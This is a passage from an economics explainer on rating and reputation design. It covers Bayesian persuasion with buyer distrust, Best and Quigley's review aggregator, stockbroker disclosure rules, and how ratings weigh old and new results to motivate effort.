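
The contents of the record depend on what buyers do. Ko calls an action *revealing* if its payoff depends on the state, so that whoever takes it finds out what the state was. For example, buying a phone is revealing, but declining to buy one is not.

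In Ko's market, a product is good with probability 0.3. The best one-shot policy recommends all the good products and three in seven of the bad ones, so 60% of all products sell, compared with 30% under full disclosure.

| What later buyers see | Probability under the announced policy | Probability under the alternative | Bayes factor multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy", product good | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
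| "Buy", product bad | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| "Don't buy" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

Half of the recommended products are bad even though the seller does exactly what was announced. A run of bad luck can therefore push the factor above α. Buyers then stop buying, so they learn nothing more and their distrust is permanent. Under full disclosure, no recommended product is bad, so the factor never rises above 1 and buyers never switch.

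If α is below 1.4, a seller whose first sale is bad loses all later buyers. Half of sellers fail this way and others fail later, so average sales eventually drop below 30%. A patient seller therefore does better to disclose everything. In Ko's simulations with α at 1.39, only about 32% of sellers still had buyers' trust after 200 periods. Full disclosure beat the one-shot optimum for α up to a threshold between 1.6 and 1.7. A mixture of the two sometimes did better than either, and the best mixture moved toward full disclosure as buyers became quicker to switch.

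Ko's three propositions show how much this depends on the market. If every action is revealing, buyers may lose faith for a while, but the evidence eventually restores it, and the one-shot optimum is best for a patient enough sender. If the sender always prefers a non-revealing action, the one-shot optimum is best at any level of patience. Ko illustrates the second case with a traffic authority that puts up a warning sign whenever it is enforcing the speed limit, and three times in seven when it isn't. Drivers who see the sign slow down, so they never learn whether the limit was being enforced. Drivers who see no sign speed up and aren't caught, which is consistent with the announced policy.

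The third proposition covers markets like the one for phones, where the sender wants receivers to take a revealing action that they would not take without persuasion. If the sender gains equally from that action in both states, full disclosure does better when α is low enough and the sender is patient enough. A platform could avoid this case by publishing what was wrong with the products it advised against. Each "don't buy" that proved correct would then multiply the Bayes factor by 0.7, and buyers who had lost trust in the platform could regain it.

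The case for full disclosure also depends on buyers losing trust very easily, since a Bayes factor of 1.7 is weak evidence. Under the announced policy, half of all sales multiply the factor by 0.6 and half by 1.4, so it stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever passes α is at most 1/α. With α at 3, at most a third of sellers would ever lose buyers' trust, and sellers using the one-shot optimum would still sell at least 40% of products, compared with 30% under full disclosure.

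In Ko's model, buyers also always learn the true quality of what they bought. If one review in ten were wrong and buyers allowed for this, a fully truthful seller would have a 10% chance of a bad review on the first sale. That review would multiply the Bayes factor by 6.6, so full disclosure would no longer protect the seller from permanent distrust.

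## Publish a summary of the record and hide the rest

When one review in ten is wrong, a full public record limits an honest seller to 0.296 per phone. The *review aggregator* that Best and Quigley propose does better by judging the seller on many reviews together. It is a platform that collects all the reviews and shows buyers only a rating of "good" or "bad". It works as follows:

1. The seller starts with a good rating, which lasts for T reviews.
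2. The seller still tells each buyer "buy" or "don't buy", and buyers follow the advice as long as the rating is good.
3. After T reviews, the platform counts the bad ones. If there are fewer than a limit X, the seller keeps the good rating for another T reviews.
4. If there are X or more, the rating is bad for Z periods. Buyers ignore the seller during that time, so nothing sells. Then a new good phase begins.

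Buyers know these rules and the current rating, but not how many reviews have come in since the last test. The seller knows how many reviews remain before the next test. The seller doesn't see individual reviews, but knows which phones were bad and so has a fair idea of the count.

Best and Quigley prove that, with the right T, X and Z and a patient enough seller, average gains can get arbitrarily close to those under commitment. In the 2024 journal version, they conclude that coarse summaries can support, without loss, any communication that the seller prefers to the one-shot outcome.

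### How many reviews the test needs

Suppose p is 0.9 and the platform wants the two-thirds rule, under which half of the phones sold are bad. Good phones draw bad reviews 10% of the time and bad phones 90% of the time, so half of all reviews are bad, and the platform sets the limit at 50%. A seller who followed the two-thirds rule exactly would fail about half the tests, so the seller has to lie a little less to leave a margin for bad luck.

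If b is the share of bad phones among those sold, then

share of bad reviews = 0.1 + 0.8b

share of phones sold = (1/3) / (1 − b).

The second formula holds because the seller recommends every good phone, and good phones make up 1 − b of all sales.

With T = 1,000, the share of bad reviews has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. A seller who stays three standard deviations below the limit aims for 45.3% bad reviews and fails about one test in 740. b can then be 44%, so the seller can lie about 39% of the bad phones and sell 60% of all phones.

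| Reviews per test (T) | Bad reviews the seller aims for | Bad phones recommended | Share of phones sold | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 24% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 39% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 48.5% | 46% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 49.5% | 49% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the seller lies at a constant rate, although the seller in the model can lie more at some times than at others. The theorem is also about what happens as T grows, not about these numbers. But the table shows that most of the gain comes early and the rest very slowly. With tests of 100 reviews, the seller already sells far more phones than with the full public record. The aggregator needs about 17,000 reviews per test, however, to do better than the coin in a cup, which earned the seller 0.648.

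Long phases also require a much more patient seller than the full public record does, where a δ of 0.79 was enough for honesty. Even at δ = 0.99, income 1,000 buyers away is worth less than 1/20,000 of its face value today, so a seller at the start of a 1,000-review phase has almost no reason to care about the test.

### Why buyers must not know their place in line

A seller who is even slightly impatient would use up the permitted lies first instead of lying at a constant rate, because a sale now is worth more than a sale later. With T = 1,000, the seller would recommend every phone to the first 660 buyers, who would get 220 good phones and 440 bad ones. The seller would then tell the truth until another 340 good phones had sold.

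A buyer who hears "buy" and doesn't know her place in line can trust the advice, since 560 of the 1,000 recommended phones are good. But suppose the platform hides every review until the test and shows buyers how many sales have been made. The first 660 buyers then realize that the seller is recommending everything. Their chance of getting a good phone is only 1/3, so they refuse to buy. No reviews come in, and the phase can't progress.

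Delay alone is therefore not enough in general. Best and Quigley point out that earlier work had shown the value of delaying information when all the players are long-lived. Buyers who trade only once respond to nothing but their own chance of a good phone, so the platform also has to hide their position. (In some cases delay alone could do as well, but the analysis would be much harder.)

A visible count would cause the same trouble at the end of a phase. A seller with 450 bad reviews and 20 sales to go can't reach the limit of 500, so they recommend everything. The aggregator works because buyers can't tell these moments from the rest of the phase. Such moments can be rare. If the platform wants honesty, it has to let the seller lie with certainty on only a tiny share of occasions, but the test fails without that allowance.

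In the model, the platform shuffles the order of buyers within a phase so that no buyer can work out her position from the date. Best and Quigley mention random phase lengths as an alternative.

### The limit decides who gains

An honest seller gets 10% bad reviews when p is 0.9, and one who follows the two-thirds rule gets 50%. The platform can set the limit anywhere between the two. If phases are long enough for the safety margin to be negligible, the average gains are:

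| Policy | Seller | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Full public record, honest seller | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Aggregator, limit just above 10% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Aggregator, limit of 18% | 0.370 | 0.296 |
| Aggregator, limit of 30% | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Aggregator, limit just below 50% | 0.667 | 0 |

With a limit below 18%, both sides do better than under the full public record. Above that, the seller gains and buyers lose.

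Best and Quigley work out which limit a platform would choose if it took a fixed share of sellers' gains. The platform needs buyers as well as sellers, so it doesn't simply favor the side that pays. The best ratio of the seller's gain to the buyers' gain is

(1 + ε_S − γ²) / (γ × ε_C),

where ε_S and ε_C measure how strongly sellers and buyers respond to their gain per trade when they decide whether to join, and γ measures how much each side is drawn by the presence of the other. If both responses are 1 and γ is 1/2, the ratio is 3.5. In the phone market, this means a limit of about 39%, which gives the seller 0.52 and buyers 0.15. Buyers then get half of what an honest seller would give them under a full public record. The comparison is kinder to the platform when reviews are very noisy. With p close to 1/2, a full public record supports almost no trade, so buyers are likely to gain from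 an aggregator even if the platform leans toward sellers.

### What the bad rating costs

A bad rating has to be harsh enough to deter lying, but while it lasts, it also stops sales of good phones. With T = 1,000 and a limit of 50%, a seller who recommended everything would sell to 1,000 buyers in a row and then fail. A very patient seller would prefer to sell 60% of phones without interruption only if the bad rating lasts at least 680 periods.

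A longer bad phase makes the seller more cautious. With a bad phase of 1,000 periods, a very patient seller who again lies at a constant rate would stay only about two standard deviations below the limit and fail one test in 40. The seller would keep a margin of three standard deviations only if the bad phase lasted about 13,000 periods, eight times as long as a good phase. Such punishments would be so rare that average sales would fall only from 0.60 to 0.59, but a seller who failed through bad luck would in effect be out of business.

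### A disclosure rule for stockbrokers

Best and Quigley compare their aggregator with a rule for American stockbrokers. Brokerages want their clients to buy, and around 2000 their analysts recommended buying far more often than selling. In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's self-regulator, began to require that each research report with a rating show the percentages of "buy", "hold" and "sell" among all the securities the firm rated, updated every quarter. FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports* contains the text of the rule.

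Best and Quigley report that "buy" fell from 60% of recommendations to 51% almost at once and to 42% by the following year. Prices also reacted more strongly to the remaining "buy" calls. Both changes fit their model. Before the rule, clients could judge a broker only by their own experience, so communication was as limited as in the phone market with a full public record. After the rule, clients could also see how often the broker said "buy" to everyone. A broker with many clients could then keep "buy" to a fixed share of recommendations, giving it first to every investment that looked good and then to others at random until the share was reached. If a third of investments are good, as in the phone example, clients have reason to follow the advice as long as "buy" makes up no more than two-thirds of recommendations.

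This works only because the broker in the model advises many clients at once and doesn't care which of them buys. When buyers arrive one after another, an impatient seller uses up the quota of "buy" messages on the first two-thirds of them, whatever the quality. "Buy" then carries no information about quality, even if buyers don't know their place in line. The aggregator avoids this problem by counting bad reviews instead of "buy" messages. The brokerage rule had no such count and no fixed penalty for a broker who said "buy" too often.

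The evidence that disclosure caused the fall is suggestive at best. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) summarizes a study of 438,000 recommendations by 463 firms. The share of "buy" calls had peaked at 74% and began to fall in mid-2000, two years before the rule, as the economy and the stock market weakened. It fell fastest in the second half of 2002, from 60% to 45%, when the disclosure requirement took effect. The published study, *Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006), attributes the decline at least partly to the rule.

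But besides requiring disclosure, the rule stopped investment bankers from supervising analysts and banned bonuses tied to particular deals. A legal settlement with the largest investment banks followed in 2003. These changes could have reduced "buy" calls even if no client had looked at the percentages.

The reforms may not have left clients better informed, either. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that "buy" calls became rarer and more informative, as the model predicts. But neutral and negative calls became less informative, and so did recommendations as a whole. Many brokers also switched from five grades to three, which makes it harder to compare advice before and after the reforms.

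The share of "buy" calls did not stay low either. Chen and Chen (2013), in *Brokers’ Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations*, studied 50 large brokers from 2003 to 2011, when the rule was in force throughout, and found that the share trended upward. They think a high share mostly reflected brokers choosing to cover better companies, and found that investors did not fully understand the percentages.

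The episode therefore can't test the aggregator's central idea, which is to hide the date of the test and the running count. Best and Quigley suggest a laboratory test. They also tentatively propose changing the rule so that clients see a coarser rating that is slow to recover, only the broker and the regulator know the review period, and the budget for "buy" calls depends on how the advice turns out. FINRA's successor rule, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, still requires the plain percentages.

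### Ratings that keep a reputation alive

The aggregator doesn't need buyers to suspect that the seller is a commitment type. If they do, hiding most of the record also keeps them from ruling it out. Under a full public record, buyers' odds that an ordinary seller was the type who lies about 45% of bad phones halved about every 138 bad phones. If a buyer learns only what the seller said about the latest bad phone, those odds fall by at most 10%, however long the seller has been in business.

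Mehmet Ekmekci proved in 2011 that a rating with finitely many grades can make such a reputation permanent. With the right rating, the seller can always expect to earn almost as much as under commitment, not just at the start. *The Dual Role of Ratings* (Vong, 2019) describes how this works. At the top grade, an ordinary seller makes little effort but still gets a high price. At the bottom grade, effort and price are both low. At all the grades in between, the seller makes an effort in the hope of reaching the top. Ekmekci also found finite ratings that make almost all buyers better off at the seller's expense.

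Ekmekci found that, without a commitment type, censoring the record can't improve what the players earn. This seems to contradict the result for the aggregator. The results probably differ because a buyer who sees a grade based on a censored record knows as much as the seller about how the next review will change it, whereas with the aggregator only the seller knows how close the test is.

### Demanding the truth only some of the time

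Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms*, study a platform that knows more about the buyers than the seller does. Before each sale, the platform sends the seller a signal about the buyer. After certain signals, the seller must tell the truth, and the platform permanently expels the seller for recommending a bad product that the buyer then buys. After all other signals, the seller may lie as often as buyers will tolerate.

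In the phone market all buyers are alike, so the signal can be a random label. Suppose the platform demands the truth for a share α of buyers. The seller earns 1/3 on average from these protected buyers and 2/3 from the others. Lying to a protected buyer brings in 1 now but replaces all later income with whatever the seller can earn elsewhere, so the seller tells the truth if

2/3 − α/3 ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + average income elsewhere.

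If the seller can earn nothing elsewhere, the platform can protect every buyer when δ is at least 3/4, the same threshold as under a full public record with perfect reviews. At δ = 2/3, it can protect only half. Trying to protect more would backfire, because the seller is honest with the protected half only to keep the income from misleading the others.

A seller who can't tell eager buyers from wary ones may have to lie less often to keep the wary ones buying, which also benefits the eager ones. Arieli and colleagues show that once the seller has chosen which buyers to protect, the best way to group the rest is the same as in the one-shot problem, which has a fast algorithm. Choosing which buyers to protect is harder to compute.

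Expulsion after a single offense depends on accurate evidence, and in this model the platform always learns whether a buyer got a bad product. If one review in ten were wrong, the platform would expel an honest seller after about ten protected sales on average. The platform would then do better to judge the seller on many reviews, as the aggregator does.

### When the rated firm pays

Credit rating agencies and some review sites charge the firms they rate. Vong asks whether a rater who only wants to maximize those fees will still get firms to work hard. In the model, a firm is either competent or inept, and only the firm knows which. Consumers pay in advance what they expect the service to be worth, where a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

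Suppose both kinds of firm are equally common. A competent firm gets good results 90% of the time if it works and 10% if it doesn't, while an inept firm gets them 10% of the time whether or not it works. The rater offers two schemes. Under the scheme meant for competent firms, the rating is 1 after a good result and 0 after a bad one. Under the scheme meant for inept firms, it is always 0.

Consumers pay 0.9 to a firm with a 1, because that firm must be competent. A firm with a 0 has a 1 in 11 chance of being competent but unlucky last time, so consumers pay it about 0.17. With δ at 0.95, fear of this drop keeps a competent firm working as long as effort costs no more than 0.55.

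The rater needs inept firms as customers, because if only competent firms took part, a bad result would no longer raise doubts about a firm's ability. The rater could then motivate effort only through periods in which consumers expected the firm to shirk and paid little, which would reduce the gains from trade. A full public record has a similar problem in the long run, because after enough good results consumers would be nearly certain of the firm's ability and the firm could stop trying.

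The rater's self-interest leads to an efficient outcome here, since every competent firm works all the time. But the rater keeps the whole benefit. Each firm earns 0.1 per period, the same as without a rating, and consumers gain nothing on average.

### Trust and leaks

Best and Quigley argue that their platform needs less commitment than a seller who wants to persuade. The platform knows nothing about a phone before the sale and promises only to use a fixed rule to summarize reviews that would otherwise be public. It could prove it kept this promise by publishing all the reviews after each test. On a real platform, however, the next buyers would also learn from this that a new phase had just begun, so the platform would have to publish late or at irregular times.

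A platform whose income comes from commissions also has a reason to cheat, because it earns nothing from a seller whose rating is bad. It may be tempted to pass a seller with large sales, and sellers who expect this will not fear the test. If rated firms pay the rater, it can also sell them good ratings. Vong gives the example of the Better Business Bureau, an American organization that grades companies. Its national council expelled the Los Angeles branch after the discovery in 2009 that several restaurants in Southern California had paid for high ratings.

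Even with an honest designer, these systems fail if buyers pool what they know. Buyers who post their purchases and reviews on a forum can reconstruct the count. Remembering one old rating may also be enough to undermine the system. A buyer who sees a good rating today and remembers a bad one from last week knows that a new phase has just begun, which is when an impatient seller recommends everything. In the ratee-pays scheme, a single 1 proves that a firm is competent, so buyers who remember it would not think less of the firm after a later 0, and the firm would lose its reason to work. Sites like eBay, which show how many people have left feedback, would reveal a buyer's place in line if they tested sellers at fixed intervals.

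## Weigh old results against new ones

The review aggregator counts every review in a phase equally, then resets to zero. Most real ratings don't reset, so the designer has to decide how much a result from last year should count relative to one from last week.

If a rating only has to predict the next sale, old results should count for less when sellers change quickly and for more when single results are noisy. A designer who wants sellers to work hard may need different weights, and in some cases should count a good old result against the seller.

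### Why effort fades

The standard model of this problem, from Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), is about workers. In each round, a worker's result is the sum of effort, ability and luck. Nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's ability. Employers see past results but not effort. Because they compete for the worker, they pay the output they expect before each round. No contract rewards effort, but a good result raises employers' estimate of the worker's ability, which raises later pay. In a marketplace, the worker corresponds to the seller and the employers to the buyers.

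Employers know how much effort the worker has reason to make, and they subtract that amount from each result before judging ability. The worker still has to make the effort, because anyone who did less would look less able.

Hörner and Lambert use a simple version in which ability never changes. It has a mean of 0 and a variance of v, luck has a variance of 1, and an effort of A costs the worker A²/2. After t results, employers' best estimate of ability is

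(sum of results − sum of expected efforts) / (t + 1/v).

With v = 1, one more unit of output raises the estimate by 1/2 after the first round, by 1/3 after the second and by only 1/100 after the ninety-ninth. A long record therefore gives a worker little reason to work hard. If the career never ends and δ is 0.9, the worker chooses an effort of 1.56 in the first round, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.08 in the hundredth. The efficient level is 1, where another unit of effort costs as much as it produces, so under a full public record workers put in too much effort at first and eventually almost none.

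### Three rounds of work

Hörner and Lambert look for the rating that draws out the most effort in total. Their smallest useful example has three rounds. The designer sees each result and gives the next employer a rating, and no employer sees the ratings that earlier employers saw. Before the second round, the designer has only one result and does best to show it. Before the third, it can choose a weight w and report

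w × first result + (1 − w) × second result.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and v is 1. Equal weights give the same effort as showing both results, because employers would weight them equally themselves. An extra unit of output in the first round then raises second-round pay by 1/2 and third-round pay by 1/3. Those gains are worth 0.25 and 0.083 in the first round, so the worker chooses an effort of 0.333. In the second round, only third-round pay is still to come, so effort is 0.167. In the third round, effort is zero because the worker has nothing left to gain.

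The designer can improve on this by moving weight to the second result. When the worker produces that result, third-round pay is one round away, so a raise in that pay is worth twice as much to the worker as it was in the first round. But uneven weights make the rating less accurate, so the employer responds to it less. The best weights depend on how uncertain the worker's ability is.

| Variance of ability | Last rating | Weights on first and second results | Effort in round 1 | Effort in round 2 | Total |
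|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both results count equally | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Best for effort | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.292 | 0.228 | 0.519 |
| 8 | Both results count equally | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.562 | 0.235 | 0.797 |
| 8 | Best for effort | −0.55 and 1.55 | 0.342 | 0.579 | 0.921 |

The gain is about 4% when the variance is 1 and 15% when it is 8. In both cases, effort falls in the first round and rises by more in the second.

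### How a good result can count against a worker

The negative weight looks perverse because, if two workers have the same second-round result, the one who did better in the first round gets the lower rating.

Ability affects both results equally and the weights add up to 1, so an extra unit of ability raises the rating by 1. An extra unit of effort in the second round raises it by 1.55. Subtracting part of the first result removes some of what ability contributed to the second, which makes the rating more sensitive to recent effort. The third employer knows the weights but still pays more for a higher rating because it indicates higher ability.

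A good first result still benefits the worker overall. One more unit of output in the first round raises second-round pay by 0.89 and lowers third-round pay by 0.41. With a discount factor δ of 0.5, the gain is worth 0.44 today and the loss 0.10, so the worker chooses an effort of 0.34.

The weight turns negative when the variance of ability exceeds (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). This threshold is 3 at δ = 0.5 but 19 at δ = 0.9, so in the three-round example negative weights suit impatient workers whose ability is very uncertain.

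The rating that draws out the extra effort gives the third employer less information about ability. When ability has a variance of 8, showing both results would reduce the employer's uncertainty to a variance of 0.47, but the best rating for effort reduces it only to 2.02. The employer learns less from that rating than from either result alone.

### Two rates of forgetting

In a long career, ability changes, and old results become less relevant. Hörner and Lambert model this in continuous time, with ability drifting back toward its average while random shocks push it away. They prove that no rating draws out more effort than the best *linear* rating, which is a weighted sum of past results. Adding random noise only lowers effort. (The proof needs continuous time. In the three-round example, the weights above are the best among linear ratings, and nobody has proved that a nonlinear rating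 couldn't do better.)

If the designer has been watching the worker for a long time, the best weight on a result of age t is proportional to

e^(−κt) + c × e^(−rt), where c = √r × (1 − √r) / (κ − √r).

Here r is the worker's discount rate, and κ is the rate at which someone who only wanted to estimate current ability would discount old results. Time is scaled so that ability drifts back to its average at rate 1. The first term is the weight given by Bayes' rule, and the second adjusts that weight for the worker's patience.

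If r is 1, c is zero and the designer should show employers the best estimate of ability. If r is below 1, c is positive and old results count for longer than their value as evidence justifies, because a patient worker cares about ratings far in the future. If r is between 1 and κ², old results count against the worker.

Suppose ability drifts back at 10% a year, the Bayesian rate is 40% a year and the worker discounts the future at 30% a year. Then r is 3 and κ is 4. A good result raises the worker's rating for a little under six years and lowers it slightly after that. If the worker discounted the future at 5% a year, a good result would always raise the rating, and from its eighth year on, most of its remaining weight would come from the slow second term.

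The gain over a full public record depends only on r. If effort costs are quadratic, Hörner and Lambert's formulas imply that effort rises by a factor of (1 + √r)²/(4√r). The gain is 8% in the example with r = 3. It is 12.5% if the worker's discount rate is four times the rate at which ability drifts back, or a quarter of it, and one-third if the ratio is nine or a ninth. So these weights are worth the trouble mainly when one rate is much larger than the other.

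### Windows and exponential averages

Few platforms would use the sum of two exponentials. Many use a moving window, as Airbnb does when it bases its Superhost badge on the previous twelve months. Another simple method is an *exponential average*, in which each new result moves the score a fixed fraction of the way toward that result, so the weight on every older result shrinks by the same fraction each time. The platform has to store only the current score.

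Hörner and Lambert prove that the best exponential average always draws out more effort than any moving window. In the example with r = 3 and κ = 4, the comparison is as follows:

| Rating | Effort (efficient level = 1) | Share of the variation in ability that employers can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Full public record | 0.429 | 60% |
| Best moving window, about 2.4 years | 0.428 | 53% |
| Best exponential average | 0.457 | 57% |
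| Best rating of any kind | 0.462 | 56% |

The exponential average achieves most of the possible gain. It discounts old results at a rate of κ√r, here 69% a year, which is faster than the Bayesian rate because the worker is impatient. The window does worse than the exponential average on both counts because it gives a result full weight until the day it drops out and none afterward.

A platform committed to a window still has to choose its length. In a 2010 study of online marketplaces, Christina Aperjis and Ramesh Johari found that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but higher-quality sellers less truthful.

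In the career-concerns model, the window that draws the most effort depends on how patient the seller is. Suppose a seller's ability is constant with a variance of 0.1, luck again has a variance of 1, and buyers see only the average of the last 10 results. A seller with a δ of 0.99 chooses an effort of 0.47, and one with a δ of 0.9 chooses 0.29. If the window grows to 100 results, buyers respond almost twice as strongly to the average because it is more reliable, but each result moves the average by a tenth as much, for ten times as long. The patient seller's effort rises to 0.57 and the impatient seller's falls to 0.08, so a platform with both kinds of seller can't choose one window that is best for both.

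### When old ratings stay visible

All these gains depend on hiding old ratings. In the three-round example, the second employer's rating is the first result. If the third employer also knew that rating, they could subtract the first result from the new rating and work out the second result. This would have the same effect as showing both results, and total effort would fall from 0.92 back to 0.80.

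The same happens in continuous time. A rating with the weights above changes over time differently from ability, and buyers who remember old ratings would use the pattern to improve their estimates. Hörner and Lambert show that when buyers remember old ratings and the designer has only one measure of performance, full disclosure is the best rating of the kind they study.

When there are several measures, such as reviews, returns and response times, the designer can still gain by blending them. The best public rating is again a sum of two exponentials for each measure. The Bayesian term keeps its rate, while the other decays at √r instead of r, or about 17% a year if the discount rate is 30% a year and ability drifts back at 10%. Public ratings leave the market better informed than the confidential ratings that maximize effort, but they produce less effort. If the designer must meet a fixed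 standard of accuracy, a confidential rating still produces more effort than a public one.

Since buyers can save old ratings, a platform that relies on reviews alone should expect little benefit from clever weighting.

### What the result leaves out

Hörner and Lambert assume that ability and luck follow normal distributions and that effort simply adds to output. Star ratings are far from normal because they are capped at five and most sellers reach the cap. Hörner and Lambert also consider only equilibria in which effort depends on the date and not on past results. This rules out coasting after a good month, behavior that reputation models often predict. In their model, the worker never knows more about ability than the designer does, whereas the phone seller knew exactly which phones were bad.

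The designer must also commit to the weights. Once the work is done, a designer who cared about the next employer would want to report the best estimate of ability, and a negative weight on a good result would be hard to defend to the worker.

The model's most important omission is the harm from misjudging ability. Every worker gets a job, and pay equals expected output, so an employer who overpays one worker underpays another. Hörner and Lambert say that their analysis doesn't apply to ratings meant to match consumers with products. On a platform like Airbnb, guests use ratings to choose between listings, and Decker's estimates suggest that better choices matter much more there than extra effort by hosts. Even where matching doesn't matter, the rating that produces the most effort can push workers past the efficient level if ability is uncertain enough. The designer should then add noise.

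Some evidence suggests that real ratings have a similar structure. Hörner and Lambert cite research finding that a mixture of two processes moving at different speeds explains changes in credit ratings better than a single process does. They also cite evidence that many firms judge managers against the previous year's performance, which amounts to counting old results against them. Neither pattern shows that anyone chose the weights to encourage effort. Credit ratings are also public, so the confidential version of the theory doesn't apply to them.

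### Using other workers' results

A designer usually rates many people at once, and each person's results are evidence about the others. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, studies workers whose abilities are correlated, for example because they had the same training. The model has only two periods, so there are no old results to weigh against new ones. With a single worker, full disclosure would be best.

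When there are several workers, a colleague's good result makes employers think better of the whole group, including you. They also attribute more of your good result to ability and less to effort, which weakens your reason to work. The designer can avoid this by rating each worker only on their own results, but the designer can usually do better by giving colleagues' results a small weight.

Suppose there are two workers, their abilities have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and their luck is independent. If effort costs A²/2 and the worker doesn't discount the future, effort is:

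| Variance of luck | All results shown | Own result only | Best confidential rating | Weight on colleague's result, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.204 | +14% |
| 0.25 | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.820 | −16% |

The rating should reward a worker for a colleague's success when luck matters more than ability, and penalize the worker for it when results are a good guide to ability. In this example, most of the gain comes from hiding the colleague's result, and choosing the right weight adds only about 2%.

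Yildirim also finds that ratings work better for the designer when each employer sees only its own worker's rating. If everyone sees all the ratings, employers can combine them, and no worker tries harder than before. Workers therefore prefer public ratings, since they earn the same average pay for less effort. If workers' effort costs are similar, the best public rating is again full disclosure.

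### Informing or motivating

The conflict between accuracy and effort also arises when all the evidence is equally recent. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2025), in *Motivational and informational financial ratings*, study a company insider, such as a founder or venture capitalist, who may have to sell shares before the company's value becomes clear. This value is the sum of the insider's effort and the company's underlying quality, which nobody knows. A rating agency gets one noisy signal about effort and another about quality, and chooses the weight k on the effort signal.

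In equilibrium, investors can predict how hard the insider will work, so they learn nothing useful from the effort signal. If the agency published both signals separately, investors would use only the one about quality. The share price would then not respond to effort, and an insider who was sure to sell would make no effort. If the agency instead blends the signals into one number, investors can't separate them. They have to respond to the number because it contains information about quality, and the insider can raise it by working harder.

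Suppose quality has a variance of 3, the noise in each signal has a variance of 1, and the rating is public:

| Weight on the effort signal | Rise in share price per unit of effort | Remaining variance of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2/3 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 |

The most informative rating gives no incentive, and neither does a rating based only on effort, because investors ignore it. The weight that maximizes effort is 1/(1 + 1/√(1 + v)), where v is the variance of quality. Hörner and Lambert derive the same formula for a worker. As quality becomes more uncertain, investors respond more strongly to any news about it, so the agency can put more weight on effort without investors ignoring the rating.

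If v is at least 4.83, the agency can make the share price rise one-for-one with effort. Then an insider who expects to sell soon works as hard as one who plans to stay. Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest this helps explain why venture capitalists, who usually sell within a decade, concentrate on young and uncertain companies.

The rating the agency produces depends on who pays for it. Investors want to trade on information about quality, so they pay most for k = 0. The insider pays for a blend, because a blend makes the insider's promise to work hard believable. The agency tends to sell to investors when the stock market is liquid, the insider's stake is small or an early sale is unlikely. These results count in favor of ratings that the rated firm pays for, although the model leaves out the known risk that such an agency will inflate its ratings.

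Competition between agencies doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the 2025 version, a cheap informative rating can drive out the blended rating that motivates effort, because investors who already know everything about quality ignore the blend. The 2026 revision, *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, finds that both kinds can coexist in liquid markets. The private rating still weakens the public one, since informed investors' trading makes the price less sensitive to effort.

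### When sellers score buyers

So far, a better rating has meant higher pay, so the rated party has tried to raise it. Other scores give the rated party an incentive to lower them. Companies build scores from people's purchases to estimate how much they are willing to pay, and may use these scores to set individual prices. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2020) models a long-lived consumer who buys from a series of firms. Each firm sets its price after seeing only her current score, an exponential average of noisy records of her past purchases.

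A consumer who understands this buys less in order to look less eager. Suppose she would pay 10 for a first unit, 9 for a second and so on, with fractions of a unit possible. A firm that knew this and had no production costs would charge 5, and she would buy 5 units. Now suppose each unit she buys today raises tomorrow's price by 0.1, and she expects to buy 5 units tomorrow. Another unit today then costs her 0.5 more tomorrow, so she buys as if today's price were 0.5 higher. The firm then does best by cutting its price to 4.75, and she buys 4.75 units. Her gain from today's purchase rises from 12.5 to about 13.7.

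She doesn't keep all of this, because firms account for her restraint when they read the score, and they still charge her more when she wants more. Bonatti and Cisternas find that consumers with a high average willingness to pay benefit overall, because they buy many units at the lower price. Consumers who don't realize that firms are scoring them buy as usual and are worse off. In the 2017 draft, *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination*, the combined gains of firms and consumers are highest when the score contains no information.

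Firms do best with a score that gives old purchases more weight than Bayes' rule would. Such a score predicts what the consumer wants now less accurately, so prices respond to it less at first. She then has less reason to hold back on buying, and her purchases reveal more. Firms depart from the Bayesian weights here to make the consumer care less about her score, whereas the designer in Hörner and Lambert's model does so to make the worker care more about the rating.

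It also matters whether the consumer can see her score. If she can, she can tell when a price is too high for her score, and she buys less. If she can't, she infers from a high price that her score is high and that prices will stay high. She then expects to buy little in future, so she has less to gain from lowering her score and cuts her purchases less in response to the price, which lets firms charge more. Bonatti and Cisternas find that hidden scores can leave a consumer who understands the system worse off than one who doesn't know it exists. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* on the blog Liberty Street Economics (2022), they conclude that telling people about scoring may backfire unless people can also see their scores.

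The model excludes any benefit consumers might get from data, such as better recommendations, and it considers only exponential scores. It also assumes the consumer never returns to the same firm.

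## Delete old records, good and bad

In the career-concerns model, every worker gets a job no matter how bad their record is, so there is always a new result to report. But a seller on a platform can lose all their buyers and stop getting new reviews, and the designer then has to decide how long to keep showing the old ones.

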